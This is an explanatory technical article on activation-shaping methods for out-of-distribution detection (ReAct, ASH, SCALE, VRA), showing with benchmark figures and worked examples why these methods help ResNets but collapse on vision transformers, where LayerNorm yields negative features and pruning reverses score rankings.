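# Why activation-shaping methods for out-of-distribution detection weaken on vision transformers

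## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a classifier's last features

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that lie outside what a machine-learning model learned in training. An image classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled pictures and then assigns one of them to any picture it is given, so a classifier trained only on animals will label a car as some animal. An OOD detector flags the car, and the system around it can then refer the picture to a person or decline to answer. In image classification, pictures that show one of the trained classes are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD.

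Classifiers need a separate detector because their own confidence is unreliable. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, pointed out that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. They gave the example of a medical model that never passes its difficult cases to a doctor. When they fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

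Activation-shaping methods detect unfamiliar inputs by clipping, pruning or rescaling the numbers a trained network passes to its last layer, then computing a score from the result. Researchers designed most of these methods for convolutional networks called ResNets, where they give some of the best results on the standard ImageNet benchmark. On vision transformers, which are newer and usually classify more accurately, several of the same methods do no better than chance, and some do much worse.

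### From features to a score

An image classifier of the usual kind has two parts. The feature extractor, which contains nearly all the layers, turns a picture x into a vector z of d numbers, the penultimate features. The classification head, a single linear layer, turns z into one number per class. The head stores a weight matrix W, with one row of d weights for each class, and usually a vector b of constants called biases. It computes

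ℓ = Wz + b.

The entries of ℓ are the logits. Each is a weighted sum of the same features, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. To read the logits as probabilities, the softmax function takes the exponential of each one and divides by the total, so that class c receives

p_c = exp(ℓ_c) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j).

A detector reduces all this to one number, S(x), which should be high for ID pictures. It accepts a picture as ID if S(x) reaches a threshold and flags it as OOD otherwise. A detector is called post-hoc if it works on an already trained classifier without retraining. All activation-shaping methods are post-hoc because they change z before it reaches the head and leave the network's weights unchanged.

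The oldest score in common use is the one Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, the maximum softmax probability, which is simply the largest p_c. The usual partner of activation shaping is the energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. It is the logarithm of the sum that the softmax divides by:

S(x) = log Σ_c exp(ℓ_c).

Liu and colleagues define the energy as the negative of this quantity, by analogy with physics, and then flip the sign so that ID pictures score higher. Only the flipped version matters here. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) put its typical range at 5 to 30.

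A toy classifier for cats, dogs and horses shows how the two scores differ. It has three features and no biases, with weight rows (2, 0, 1) for cat, (1, 1, 0) for dog and (0, 2, 1) for horse. A picture with features z = (2, 0, 1) gets the logits 5, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. The maximum softmax probability is 148.4/158.5, or 0.936, and the energy score is log 158.5, or 5.07. Suppose another picture gets the logits 2, −1 and −2, each exactly 3 lower. The exponentials all shrink by the same factor, so the maximum softmax probability is still 0.936, but the energy score drops to 2.07.

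The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Liu and colleagues observe that both terms tend to be higher for ID pictures, so the subtraction cancels part of the difference a detector needs. In their example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, assigned a maximum softmax probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 test picture and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. The energy scores for the same two pictures were 11.19 and 7.11.

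They also argue that ordinary training raises the energy score on ID data. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the standard training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same when a constant is added to every logit. The loss therefore does not directly set the overall level of the logits, which the energy score measures. Whether ID images end up with a higher level has to be tested, and the answer can differ from one trained network to another.

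### Reading AUROC and FPR95

The two standard measures of a detector depend only on how its scores rank pictures, not on how large the scores are. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID picture scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD picture. If three ID pictures score 9, 7 and 4 and three OOD pictures score 6, 3 and 2, then eight of the nine pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 89%. Random scores give 50%. The digit-reading network from earlier shows why ranking is the right thing to measure. It was 91% confident on noise but even more confident on real digits, and the maximum softmax probability separated the two with an AUROC of 90%.

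An AUROC far below 50% means that the score usually ranks OOD pictures above ID ones. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports an AUROC of 22.68% on the ImageNet benchmark for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 with ASH-S, a rule that prunes the smaller features and scales up the rest. An ID picture outscored an OOD picture in about 23 of every 100 pairs, compared with the 50 expected from a score with no information about familiarity. The score therefore separates the two groups fairly well but in the wrong order, and multiplying it by −1 would raise the AUROC to 77.32%. This wouldn't work as a general fix, because the same rule reaches 89.68% on a ResNet-50, where changing the sign would ruin it, and a user with no sample of OOD pictures can't notice the reversal.

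FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, measures a detector's performance at a single threshold. *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) defines it as the share of OOD pictures that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID pictures. Lower is better, and random scores give 95%. ASH-S on ViT-B/16 gave 98.71%, so at this threshold, too, it accepted a larger share of unfamiliar pictures than of familiar ones.

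FPR95 and AUROC can give different results, because a detector may improve at one threshold and get worse at others. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Liu and colleagues, replacing the maximum softmax probability with the energy score cut the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51.04% to 33.01% but raised the average AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%. On the texture photographs, FPR95 improved from 59.28% to 52.79% while AUROC fell from 88.50% to 85.22%.

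Papers also differ on which group counts as "positive". Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that this choice does not affect AUROC, provided the scores change sign when the labels are swapped, but it does change FPR95. If OOD images are the positive group, FPR95 is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD images, so figures under the two conventions are not comparable.

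### The ImageNet benchmark

Most of the evidence on activation shaping comes from one test protocol, set out in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The ID data is ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1.2 million training images. The protocol uses 45,000 of the collection's 50,000 validation images for ID testing and the other 5,000 for tuning. The OOD images come from five other collections, divided into near-OOD, which closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD, which are plainly different. Because that line is hard to draw by meaning with 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues drew it by difficulty, based on how well existing detectors did on each collection.

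The table lists the five collections. Its last column comes from *In or Out?* by Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), who looked through 400 random images from each of the older collections and counted those that actually show an object from an ImageNet class.

| Collection | Group | Images | Contents | Images showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 49,000 | 980 categories from the larger ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
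| NINCO | near | 5,879 | 64 classes, every image checked by hand | none, by design |
| iNaturalist | far | 10,000 | plants of 110 species | 2.5% |
| Textures | far | 5,640 | objects and surfaces with one of 47 patterns | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | far | 17,632 | varied photographs that human labellers judged to be OOD | 4.9% |

The protocol sets aside 1,763 OpenImage-O images for tuning, since many detectors have settings such as the share of features to prune. Near-OOD and far-OOD each get one AUROC, averaged over the collections in the group, so the small NINCO counts as much as the large SSB-hard. With a ResNet-50 and the plain energy score, Zhang and colleagues measured a wide gap between the groups, 75.89% on near-OOD and 89.47% on far-OOD. The maximum softmax probability did about as well on near-OOD (76.02%) and worse on far-OOD (85.23%).

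The mislabelled images limit how high some of these AUROCs can go. If the 41.6% of SSB-hard images that contain ImageNet objects score like ordinary ImageNet images, a detector that ranks every true OOD image correctly will still get only half of the pairs that include a mislabelled image right, for an AUROC of about 79%. For Textures, where some images of stripes show zebras, which are an ImageNet class, the same calculation gives about 87%.

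The errors also bias comparisons between networks. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a photograph of an empty desert road includes a pole, which is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised the pole with high confidence, and the benchmark counts that as a failure to flag an OOD picture. A ResNet-50 recognised nothing with confidence, which counts as a correct detection. A transformer may therefore look somewhat worse on these collections than it is. But images that score like ID pictures pull the AUROC towards 50%, so they cannot by themselves explain a value of 23%.

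### What ResNet, ViT and Swin pass to the head

Zhang and colleagues ran the protocol on ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T (the smallest standard version of the Swin Transformer), using pretrained networks from torchvision, a public library of vision models. The networks correctly classify 76.18%, 81.14% and 81.59% of the ID test images, respectively. Each ends in a linear head like the one described above, but they compute its input features differently.

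ResNet-50 is a convolutional network that turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position, one per channel. The last operation on this grid is a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Average pooling then averages each channel over the 49 positions, producing a vector of 2,048 features, none of them negative. A feature is exactly zero only if the ReLU gave zero at every position, and it is large if the pattern its channel responds to is strong or covers much of the picture.

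The Vision Transformer (ViT), described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), ends with a set of vectors called tokens instead of a grid of channels. ViT-B/16, for example, cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and maps each patch to a token of 768 numbers, so a 224-by-224-pixel picture gives 196 patch tokens. The network adds one more token, the class token, which belongs to no patch. Its starting value is learned in training and is the same for every picture. In each of the 12 layers, self-attention lets every token take in information from all the others, so the class token gradually collects a summary of the whole picture. After the last layer, the network keeps only the class token as its representation of the image.

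One step remains before the head, an operation called LayerNorm. For a vector with mean μ and standard deviation σ across its entries, LayerNorm replaces each entry x_i with

γ_i (x_i − μ) / σ + β_i,

where the scale γ_i and the shift β_i are fixed numbers that the network learned in training. Subtracting the mean puts some entries above zero and some below, and no ReLU follows to remove the negative ones. The head of ViT-B/16 thus receives 768 features of both signs. Kim and colleagues plotted these values for ImageNet test pictures and found a substantial share of them below zero, against none at all in ResNet-50.

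The Swin Transformer (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) lies between these designs. It also turns patches into tokens, but it starts with patches of 4 by 4 pixels, restricts self-attention to small windows that shift from layer to layer, and merges neighbouring tokens as it goes. A 224-pixel picture ends up as a 7-by-7 grid, as in ResNet-50, with 768 numbers per position in Swin-T and 1,024 in the larger Swin-B. Swin averages over the grid instead of using a class token, and *Swin Transformer* reports that this is just as accurate for classification.

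Swin averages its features over positions, as a ResNet does, but it applies LayerNorm first, so the averaged features behave differently. *Relaxed Attention for Transformer Models* (2022) places layer normalisation and average pooling before Swin's final layer, and the Swin code in Towhee, an open-source software library, applies them in that order. The network normalises the vector at each of the 49 positions, then averages the results. Leaving aside the learned scale and shift, each normalised vector has zero mean, and so does their average. Pooling therefore does not eliminate negative values. It can only narrow the spread of values, when those from different positions partly cancel.

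## How activation shaping works on networks with ReLU features

The best-known activation-shaping rules date from 2021 to 2024. Each one modifies the features z, which are never negative in a ResNet, to produce a vector z′. The head then uses z′ to compute the logits for the energy score. Guglielmo and Masana timed ReAct, ASH and SCALE on a ResNet-18 and found that they increased processing time by 1% to 5%.

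### Clipping: ReAct

ReAct, from 2021, puts a ceiling c on every feature:

z′_i = min(z_i, c).

In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li set the ceiling c so that 90% of the feature values on ID pictures fall below it, which gives c = 1.00 on ResNet-50. The same ceiling applies to all features and all inputs. With a ceiling of 3, for example, the vector (5, 4, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) becomes (3, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

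The idea came from a plot of the average value of each ResNet-50 feature. The averages were nearly the same across features on ImageNet images, but on iNaturalist images they varied widely, with some far above the rest. A few very large values can produce a large logit, and so a high energy score, for an image that belongs to none of the network's classes.

The height of the ceiling strongly affects detection. Averaged over four OOD datasets, FPR95 was 58.41% without clipping, 44.57% with a ceiling at the 99th percentile (2.25) and 31.43% at the 90th. At the 65th percentile (0.50) it rose to 74.62%, worse than without clipping. That ceiling also damaged the features of ID images, and classification accuracy dropped from 75.08% to 67.14%.

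Sun and colleagues traced the outsized features to batch normalisation, which rescales each channel in ResNet-50 using a mean and variance stored during training. Those statistics describe ID pictures and may not suit others. When the researchers recomputed them on a batch of iNaturalist pictures, the feature averages evened out and the AUROC rose from 89.95% to 99.59%, compared with 96.22% for ReAct. A real detector can't do this, since it would have to know in advance which pictures are OOD. Batch normalisation cannot be the whole cause, because the same uneven pattern appeared in networks trained with two other kinds of normalisation. In those networks, ReAct lowered the FPR95 by 23.5 and 14.7 percentage points.

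VRA (variational rectified activation), from 2023, adds a lower threshold to ReAct's ceiling and sets every feature below it to zero.

### Pruning: ASH

DICE (2022) removes the weights in the classification head that contribute least to the logits and leaves the features unchanged. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduced ASH, which instead sets the smallest p percent of each input's features to zero and keeps the rest. ASH computes the cut-off separately for each image, so it needs no training data. Djurisic and colleagues also tried a fixed cut-off taken from the training set, but it did worse.

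Write Q for the sum of all the features of an input, Q_p for the sum of the features that survive pruning, and n for the number of survivors. The three versions of ASH treat a surviving feature z_i differently:

- ASH-P leaves it alone: z′_i = z_i.
- ASH-B gives all survivors the same value: z′_i = Q / n.
- ASH-S multiplies it by a factor that depends on the input: z′_i = exp(r) · z_i, where r = Q / Q_p.

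In the example vector, the features sum to Q = 12 before pruning and Q_p = 9 after pruning all but the top two, so r = Q/Q_p = 1.33 and exp(r) = 3.79. ASH-B divides the sum from before pruning equally among the remaining features, which sets each to 12/2 = 6. Guglielmo and Masana list a different formula for ASH-B, the average of the remaining features, which would set each to 9/2 = 4.5.

On ImageNet, the ASH methods work best when they prune heavily. ASH-B removes 65% of the features and ASH-S removes 90%, leaving about 205 of ResNet-50's 2,048. Classification accuracy with ASH-S falls only from 76.13% to 74.98%. Djurisic and colleagues took this as a sign that large networks compute far more detailed features than classification requires. That explains why pruning does little harm, but not why it helps detect unfamiliar pictures. They invited others to find the reason.

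"Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection" reports an experiment that pruned the smallest 65% of features and replaced the rest with random numbers between 0 and 10. The AUROC was still 90.80%, compared with 86.17% for the plain energy score. Much of the useful information therefore lies in which features are largest, even when their sizes are lost. ASH-B and ASH-S reached about 95%, so the sizes, or at least their sum, also help.

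### Rescaling: SCALE

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling for Training-Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, kept the factor from ASH-S and dropped the pruning. Their rule, SCALE, multiplies every feature by the same number:

z′ = exp(r) · z, with r = Q / Q_p as before.

The percentile p now serves only to compute r. The table shows what each rule does to the example vector, with a ceiling of 3 for ReAct and the top two features kept for the others.

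| Rule | Result for (5, 4, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | (3, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 9 |
| ASH-P | (5, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 9 |
| ASH-B | (6, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 12 |
| ASH-S | (19.0, 15.2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 34.1 |
| SCALE | (19.0, 15.2, 7.6, 3.8, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 45.5 |

The scaling factor r measures how evenly the total is spread across an input's features. If the top features hold the entire total, Q_p = Q and r = 1. If all features are equal, r reaches its maximum of one divided by the share of features kept, which is 4 in the example and about 6.7 when SCALE keeps the top 15%. Doubling every feature leaves r unchanged, because Q and Q_p both double. The limits on r are guaranteed only when all features are non-negative.

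Apart from the effect of the head's biases, SCALE multiplies each logit by exp(r). If exp(r) is 3.8, for example, logits of 5, 2 and 1 become 19.0, 7.6 and 3.8, and the energy score rises from 5.07 to 19.0. After scaling, the largest logit dominates the sum inside the energy score, so the score is close to exp(r) times the largest original logit. An input therefore scores high if the network responds strongly to one class and also spreads its response over many features.

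SCALE multiplies all features by one positive number, which keeps the logits in the same order apart from the small effect of the biases, so the accuracy of ResNet-50 stays at 76.18%. Xu and colleagues present this as an advantage over ReAct and ASH. The advantage is limited because, as Sun and colleagues had already pointed out, a system can use the shaped features for detection and the original ones for classification. This only requires running the final layer twice.

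### The gains on ResNet-50 as first published

The papers on ReAct and ASH tested ResNet-50 on iNaturalist, Textures, and the scene photograph collections SUN and Places. Xu and colleagues repeated that test for SCALE and also used the newer OpenOOD protocol. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Method | FPR95, original four sets | AUROC, original four sets | Near-OOD AUROC, OpenOOD | Far-OOD AUROC, OpenOOD |
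|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 58.41 | 86.17 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| ReAct | 31.43 | 92.95 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| DICE | 34.75 | 90.77 | – | – |
| ASH-P | 50.32 | 89.04 | – | – |
| ASH-B | 22.73 | 95.06 | – | – |
| ASH-S | 22.80 | 95.12 | 79.63 | 96.47 |
| SCALE | 20.05 | 95.71 | 81.36 | 96.53 |

In three years, these methods cut the share of OOD images mistaken for in-distribution ones from 58% to 20%, without retraining. They also worked on MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network for phones, where ASH-B raised the average AUROC from 84.91% to 92.13%.

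The gains were smaller on near-OOD pictures. SCALE reached an AUROC of 77.35% on SSB-hard, up from 72.08% for the energy score alone. That is close to the limit of about 79% if the mislabelled images score like ordinary ImageNet pictures. On Textures, SCALE reached 97.63%, well above the corresponding limit of 87%, so it must rank many texture images below ordinary ImageNet pictures even though they show an ImageNet object. A high AUROC on Textures may partly reflect the unusual look of close-up patterns.

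SCALE's performance also depends on the percentile. Its near-OOD AUROC rose from 79.31% at the 65th percentile to 81.36% at the 85th, then dropped to 73.40% at the 95th, below the AUROC of the energy score alone. Xu and colleagues chose the 85th percentile using the protocol's tuning images.

### Why clipping and rescaling help

ReAct and ASH seem to contradict each other. ReAct reduces the largest features because they cause detection errors, while ASH keeps only the largest features and, in two of its versions, often makes them larger. The two research groups that analysed these rules mathematically both modelled the features as a rectified Gaussian, which is a normal distribution with negative values replaced by zero.

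Sun and colleagues assumed that ID features have a common mean μ and standard deviation σ. In their model, OOD features vary more and have a longer tail of high values. For a rectified Gaussian, clipping at c lowers the average feature by

σ · φ(a) − (c − μ) · (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − μ) / σ,

and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The reduction grows quickly with σ. With μ = 0.5 and c = 1, it is 0.042 for σ = 0.5 and 0.198 for σ = 1. A longer upper tail increases it further, so clipping takes more from OOD features than from ID features.

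The step from features to logits is less secure. Sun and colleagues assumed that each class's weights sum to a positive number, and noted that adding a constant to every weight ensures this without changing the softmax probabilities. But this also raises every logit by that constant times the sum of the features, which changes the energy score, so the assumption is a real restriction when that score is used. ReAct still worked in their main experiments, which didn't impose the assumption.

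Xu and colleagues made two assumptions about the features. The first is that each input's features behave like independent draws from one rectified Gaussian. Statistical tests on ImageNet and five OOD collections did not reject this on average, though failing to reject a model is weak support for it. The second is that ID features have a higher mean than OOD features and the same variance. Together these give the condition on which the theory rests:

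μ_ID / σ_ID > μ_OOD / σ_OOD.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the Gaussian before ReLU sets negative values to zero. In ResNet-50, the measured ratio was higher for ImageNet than for any of the five OOD datasets.

When the ratio is high, most features are positive and the largest ones hold a smaller share of the total. If μ/σ is 1, for instance, the top 15% of a long feature vector hold about 35% of the total. If μ/σ is 0.5, they hold about 44%. Two consequences follow under the condition:

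- Pruning removes a larger share of the total from ID inputs, 65% against 56% in this example. It lowers their energy scores more and so makes detection harder.
- Scaling multiplies ID inputs by more. The factor r is 2.83 against 2.26, so exp(r) is 16.9 against 9.6, and the gap between the energy scores widens.

The proof uses some rough approximations, but the main result holds without them. With the exact averages of a rectified Gaussian, the top features' share still falls as μ/σ rises, at every percentile where the cut-off is above zero.

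The theory explains less well why SCALE gets worse above the 85th percentile. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to a quantity in their proof, C(p), which they say drops sharply near the 95th percentile. But their formula defines C(p) as the density of the standard normal distribution at its p-th percentile divided by the share of values above it. That ratio always rises with p, from 1.55 at the 85th percentile to 2.06 at the 95th. More plausibly, they also suggest that r becomes unreliable at the 95th percentile because only about 100 features remain to determine Q_p.

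A second example vector, (8, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), shows how ReAct and SCALE can both work. It has the same total as the first, 12, but concentrated in two features. Suppose the head weights all features equally, so that only the total affects the logits. Before shaping, the two inputs score the same. ReAct with a ceiling of 3 reduces the totals to 9 for the first vector and 6 for the second, while SCALE raises them to 45.5 and 32.6. Under both methods, the vector with the more even features now scores higher. ASH-P gives the concentrated vector the higher total, 12 against 9, and ASH-S leaves the two close, at 34.1 for the first and 32.6 for the second.

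Real ResNet-50 features match this description. Guglielmo and Masana sorted each input's features by size and averaged the values at each rank across inputs. OOD images had larger top-ranked values than ImageNet images and smaller lower-ranked ones. ReAct trims the excess in the largest values, and SCALE gives such inputs a smaller multiplier.

The evidence is less consistent with the claim that pruning hurts. Xu and colleagues found that pruning alone steadily lowered AUROC as they removed more features, but it raised AUROC from 86.17% to 89.04% in the original ASH experiments and from 84.03% to 85.44% in Guglielmo and Masana's experiments on ResNet-50. The theory treats all features as equally useful and compares only the average change in ID and OOD scores, but AUROC also depends on how widely scores vary within each group. Pruning could help by removing many small contributions that add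 noise to the logits, even if it lowers the average ID score more than the average OOD score.

### Where the rules fail on convolutional networks

SCALE's condition often fails even when all features are non-negative. Guglielmo and Masana found that it failed in three of the four main OpenOOD set-ups, which all use convolutional networks with rectified features. In those three, the top features' share of the total, Q_p / Q, was larger for ID inputs than for OOD inputs at most percentiles. Under the theory, scaling should then hurt and pruning should help, the reverse of its usual predictions.

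They then measured detection in the same set-ups, after tuning the methods on separate OOD images. The table gives the average AUROC in percent. CIFAR-100 is a 100-class version of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 90.00 | 80.15 | 87.51 | 84.03 |
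| ReAct | 89.31 | 80.52 | 88.13 | 87.15 |
| DICE | 82.27 | 79.80 | 87.19 | 83.80 |
| ASH-P | 89.47 | 80.34 | 88.02 | 85.44 |
| ASH-B | 77.50 | 79.79 | 89.24 | 88.75 |
| ASH-S | 82.90 | 81.52 | 90.51 | 89.68 |
| SCALE | 85.18 | 81.29 | 90.29 | 90.42 |

On CIFAR-10, every rule did worse than the energy score alone. SCALE raised the FPR95 from 48.24% to 71.77%. In the sorted features, OOD pictures had smaller values than ID pictures at the top of the list and larger ones further down, the reverse of the ImageNet pattern. This may explain the result, because the OOD pictures' more even features tended to give them the larger multiplier.

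The theory explains the other columns less well. SCALE's condition failed in three set-ups, but SCALE did worse than the energy score in only one. It must therefore have helped in at least two set-ups where the theory predicts harm over most percentiles. Tuning may have selected a percentile at which scaling still worked. Whatever the reason, checking the condition doesn't reliably show whether SCALE will help a given network.

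The choice of network seems to matter as much as the training data. With a ResNet-18, the sorted features showed the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 as on CIFAR-10, and Guglielmo and Masana concluded that the pattern depends more on the model than on the dataset. Results with DenseNet-101, another convolutional network, also suggest that the network matters. Xu and colleagues found that SCALE raised its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 92.53% to 96.16%, whereas the ResNet-18 lost almost five points. The two tests used partly different OOD collections, so the network may not explain the whole difference.

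Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found little benefit from shaping on two convolutional networks, VGG-13 and ResNet-18. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a 20-class version of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images. They combined ReAct and ASH-S with nine scores computed from the logits or softmax probabilities. They measured performance by AUGRC, the rate of undetected errors averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. Without shaping, the scores' average AUGRC was between 222 and 255 after multiplying by 1,000.

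ASH-S changed the energy score's average AUGRC by only +0.04 on VGG-13 and −0.03 on ResNet-18, with small improvements in 61% and 69% of the individual tests, respectively. ReAct worsened the average AUGRC for all nine scores on both networks, raising it for the energy score by 6.45 on VGG-13 and 8.95 on ResNet-18. The harm on VGG-13 was greatest with TinyImageNet, where AUGRC rose by an average of 29.1 over the nine scores, compared with 5.1 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

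In these experiments, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier shaped the feature map before the last pooling layer, whereas the original methods shape the penultimate features. Djurisic and colleagues found that ASH loses both accuracy and detection performance when applied earlier in ResNet-50. The ASH-S setting was also milder. It kept 35% of the values, while keeping 5% and 10% worked best in the original tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The near-zero effect of ASH-S may therefore be due as much to where and how strongly it was applied as to the networks themselves.

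## How much accuracy is lost on vision transformers

On convolutional networks, a shaping rule that suits the network badly usually lowers AUROC by a few points. The worst case so far was ASH-B on CIFAR-10, which fell 12.5 points below the energy score alone. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, two versions of ASH fall about 50 points below the energy score.

### SCALE on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16

Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran SCALE under the OpenOOD protocol as a baseline for their own detector. Its AUROC fell from 81.36% on ResNet-50 to 59.03% on ViT-B/16 for near-OOD images, and from 96.53% to 75.22% for far-OOD images. The two drops are about equal in points, but SCALE lost more than two thirds of its near-OOD margin over chance (50%) and a little less than half of its far-OOD margin.

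Guglielmo and Masana and Kim and colleagues used the same five OOD collections but reported a single average over all of them. Two of the collections are near-OOD and three are far-OOD, so the matching average for Zöngür and colleagues is

(2 × 59.03 + 3 × 75.22) / 5 = 68.7%.

The other two studies report 68.64% and 68.31%. For ResNet-50, the three averages are 90.5%, 90.42% and 90.24%.

The studies agree partly because they share a protocol and a set of test images, and because Guglielmo and Masana, like Kim and colleagues, took pretrained weights from torchvision. Their agreement confirms that the measurement is reproducible, but it is weak evidence about vision transformers with other weights.

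The next table gives the AUROC, in percent, for each collection. The ResNet-50 figures come from Guglielmo and Masana and the ViT-B/16 figures from Kim and colleagues.

| Collection | ResNet-50, energy alone | ResNet-50, SCALE | ViT-B/16, energy alone | ViT-B/16, SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 72.08 | 77.24 | 59.16 | 56.78 |
| NINCO | 79.70 | 85.27 | 66.05 | 61.34 |
| iNaturalist | 90.63 | 98.00 | 79.26 | 73.62 |
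| Textures | 88.70 | 97.62 | 79.32 | 77.31 |
| OpenImage-O | 89.06 | 93.96 | 76.49 | 72.51 |

SCALE loses between 20 and 24 points on every collection, so the loss doesn't come from any single one. Mislabelled test images can't be the main cause either, because SCALE loses 24 points even on NINCO, whose images were checked by hand.

About half of the drop comes from the energy score, before any shaping. In Guglielmo and Masana's averages, the energy score alone falls from 84.03% on ResNet-50 to 72.35% on ViT-B/16, a loss of 11.7 points. The other 10.1 points come from SCALE, which adds 6.4 points to the energy score on ResNet-50 but subtracts 3.7 on ViT-B/16. Kim and colleagues measured almost the same shift, from a gain of 6.5 points to a loss of 3.7.

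Other detectors work about as well on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50. GEN scores a picture by how concentrated its softmax probabilities are on a few classes. In the tests of Zöngür and colleagues, its near-OOD AUROC was 76.85% on ResNet-50 and 76.30% on ViT-B/16, and its far-OOD AUROC rose from 89.79% to 91.35%. A detector that compares a picture's features with those of its nearest neighbours among the training pictures did slightly better on the transformer for both near- and far-OOD pictures. ViT-B/16 therefore still responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar pictures, but the energy score captures less of that difference than these detectors do, and SCALE captures even less.

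### Pruning does most of the damage

Some methods lose more accuracy than SCALE. *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared a wider range of rules on convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-Mixers, a third family of networks. It used eight OOD collections, including scenes, plants, textures and handwritten digits, and kept the settings recommended in each method's original paper. Guglielmo and Masana instead tuned each method on separate OOD pictures and reported the best setting they found. Yang and colleagues used a different set of eight collections and took their ViT-B/16 weights from timm, another public library of vision models.

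Each cell in the table gives the average AUROC in percent on ResNet-50, then on ViT-B/16. The columns use different test images and settings, so the fairest comparison is between a rule and the energy score in the same column.

| Method | Guglielmo and Masana | Kim and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 84.03 → 72.35 | 83.71 → 72.05 | 81.01 → 67.65 | 82.0 → 79.3 |
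| ReAct | 87.15 → 79.12 | 86.92 → 78.71 | 86.54 → 76.86 | 86.2 → 81.8 |
| DICE | 83.80 → 75.53 | – | 83.64 → 71.32 | – |
| VRA | – | 87.69 → 41.40 | 88.58 → 35.66 | – |
| ASH-P | 85.44 → 22.32 | – | 83.00 → 21.17 | 83.7 → 36.8 |
| ASH-B | 88.75 → 52.57 | – | 88.62 → 46.68 | – |
| ASH-S | 89.68 → 22.68 | 89.53 → 22.89 | 90.25 → 18.52 | – |
| SCALE | 90.42 → 68.64 | 90.24 → 68.31 | – | 86.7 → 71.0 |

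Yang and colleagues tested one version of ASH. They describe it as setting features below a percentile to zero, so the table lists it as ASH-P.

ASH-P and ASH-S reverse the ranking of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs on ViT-B/16, while ASH-B comes close to a random order. ASH-S has an AUROC of 18.52%. Changing the sign of its score would raise this to 81.48%, above both the energy score and ReAct in the same column. These results don't fit Zhao and colleagues' statement that some shaping methods do no better than random guessing on transformers, or Yang and colleagues' description of ASH's result as near chance.

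A comparison of ASH-P, SCALE and ASH-S suggests that pruning causes most of the loss on vision transformers. ASH-P only prunes activations, SCALE only rescales them, and ASH-S does both. In Guglielmo and Masana's results, ASH-P lowers the AUROC on ViT-B/16 by 50.0 points relative to the energy score, SCALE lowers it by 3.7, and ASH-S lowers it by 49.7. On ResNet-50, ASH-P raises it by 1.4 points and SCALE by 6.4.

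This conflicts with a comparison elsewhere in the same paper, where Guglielmo and Masana list ASH-P as applicable to transformers, but not ASH-B, ASH-S or SCALE. They reject ASH-S and SCALE because negative features distort the scaling factor r, which ASH-P does not use. Yet ASH-P has the lowest AUROC of all the methods they ran on ViT-B/16, so the scaling factor can't explain the reversal, even if it explains SCALE's smaller loss.

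VRA, which adds a lower threshold for pruning to ReAct, provides similar evidence. In tests by Kim and colleagues on ViT-B/16, ReAct's ceiling alone raises the AUROC from 72.05% to 78.71%, whereas VRA lowers it to 41.40%. The comparison is not perfectly controlled because the two methods choose their ceilings separately, but the lower threshold is the most likely cause of the drop.

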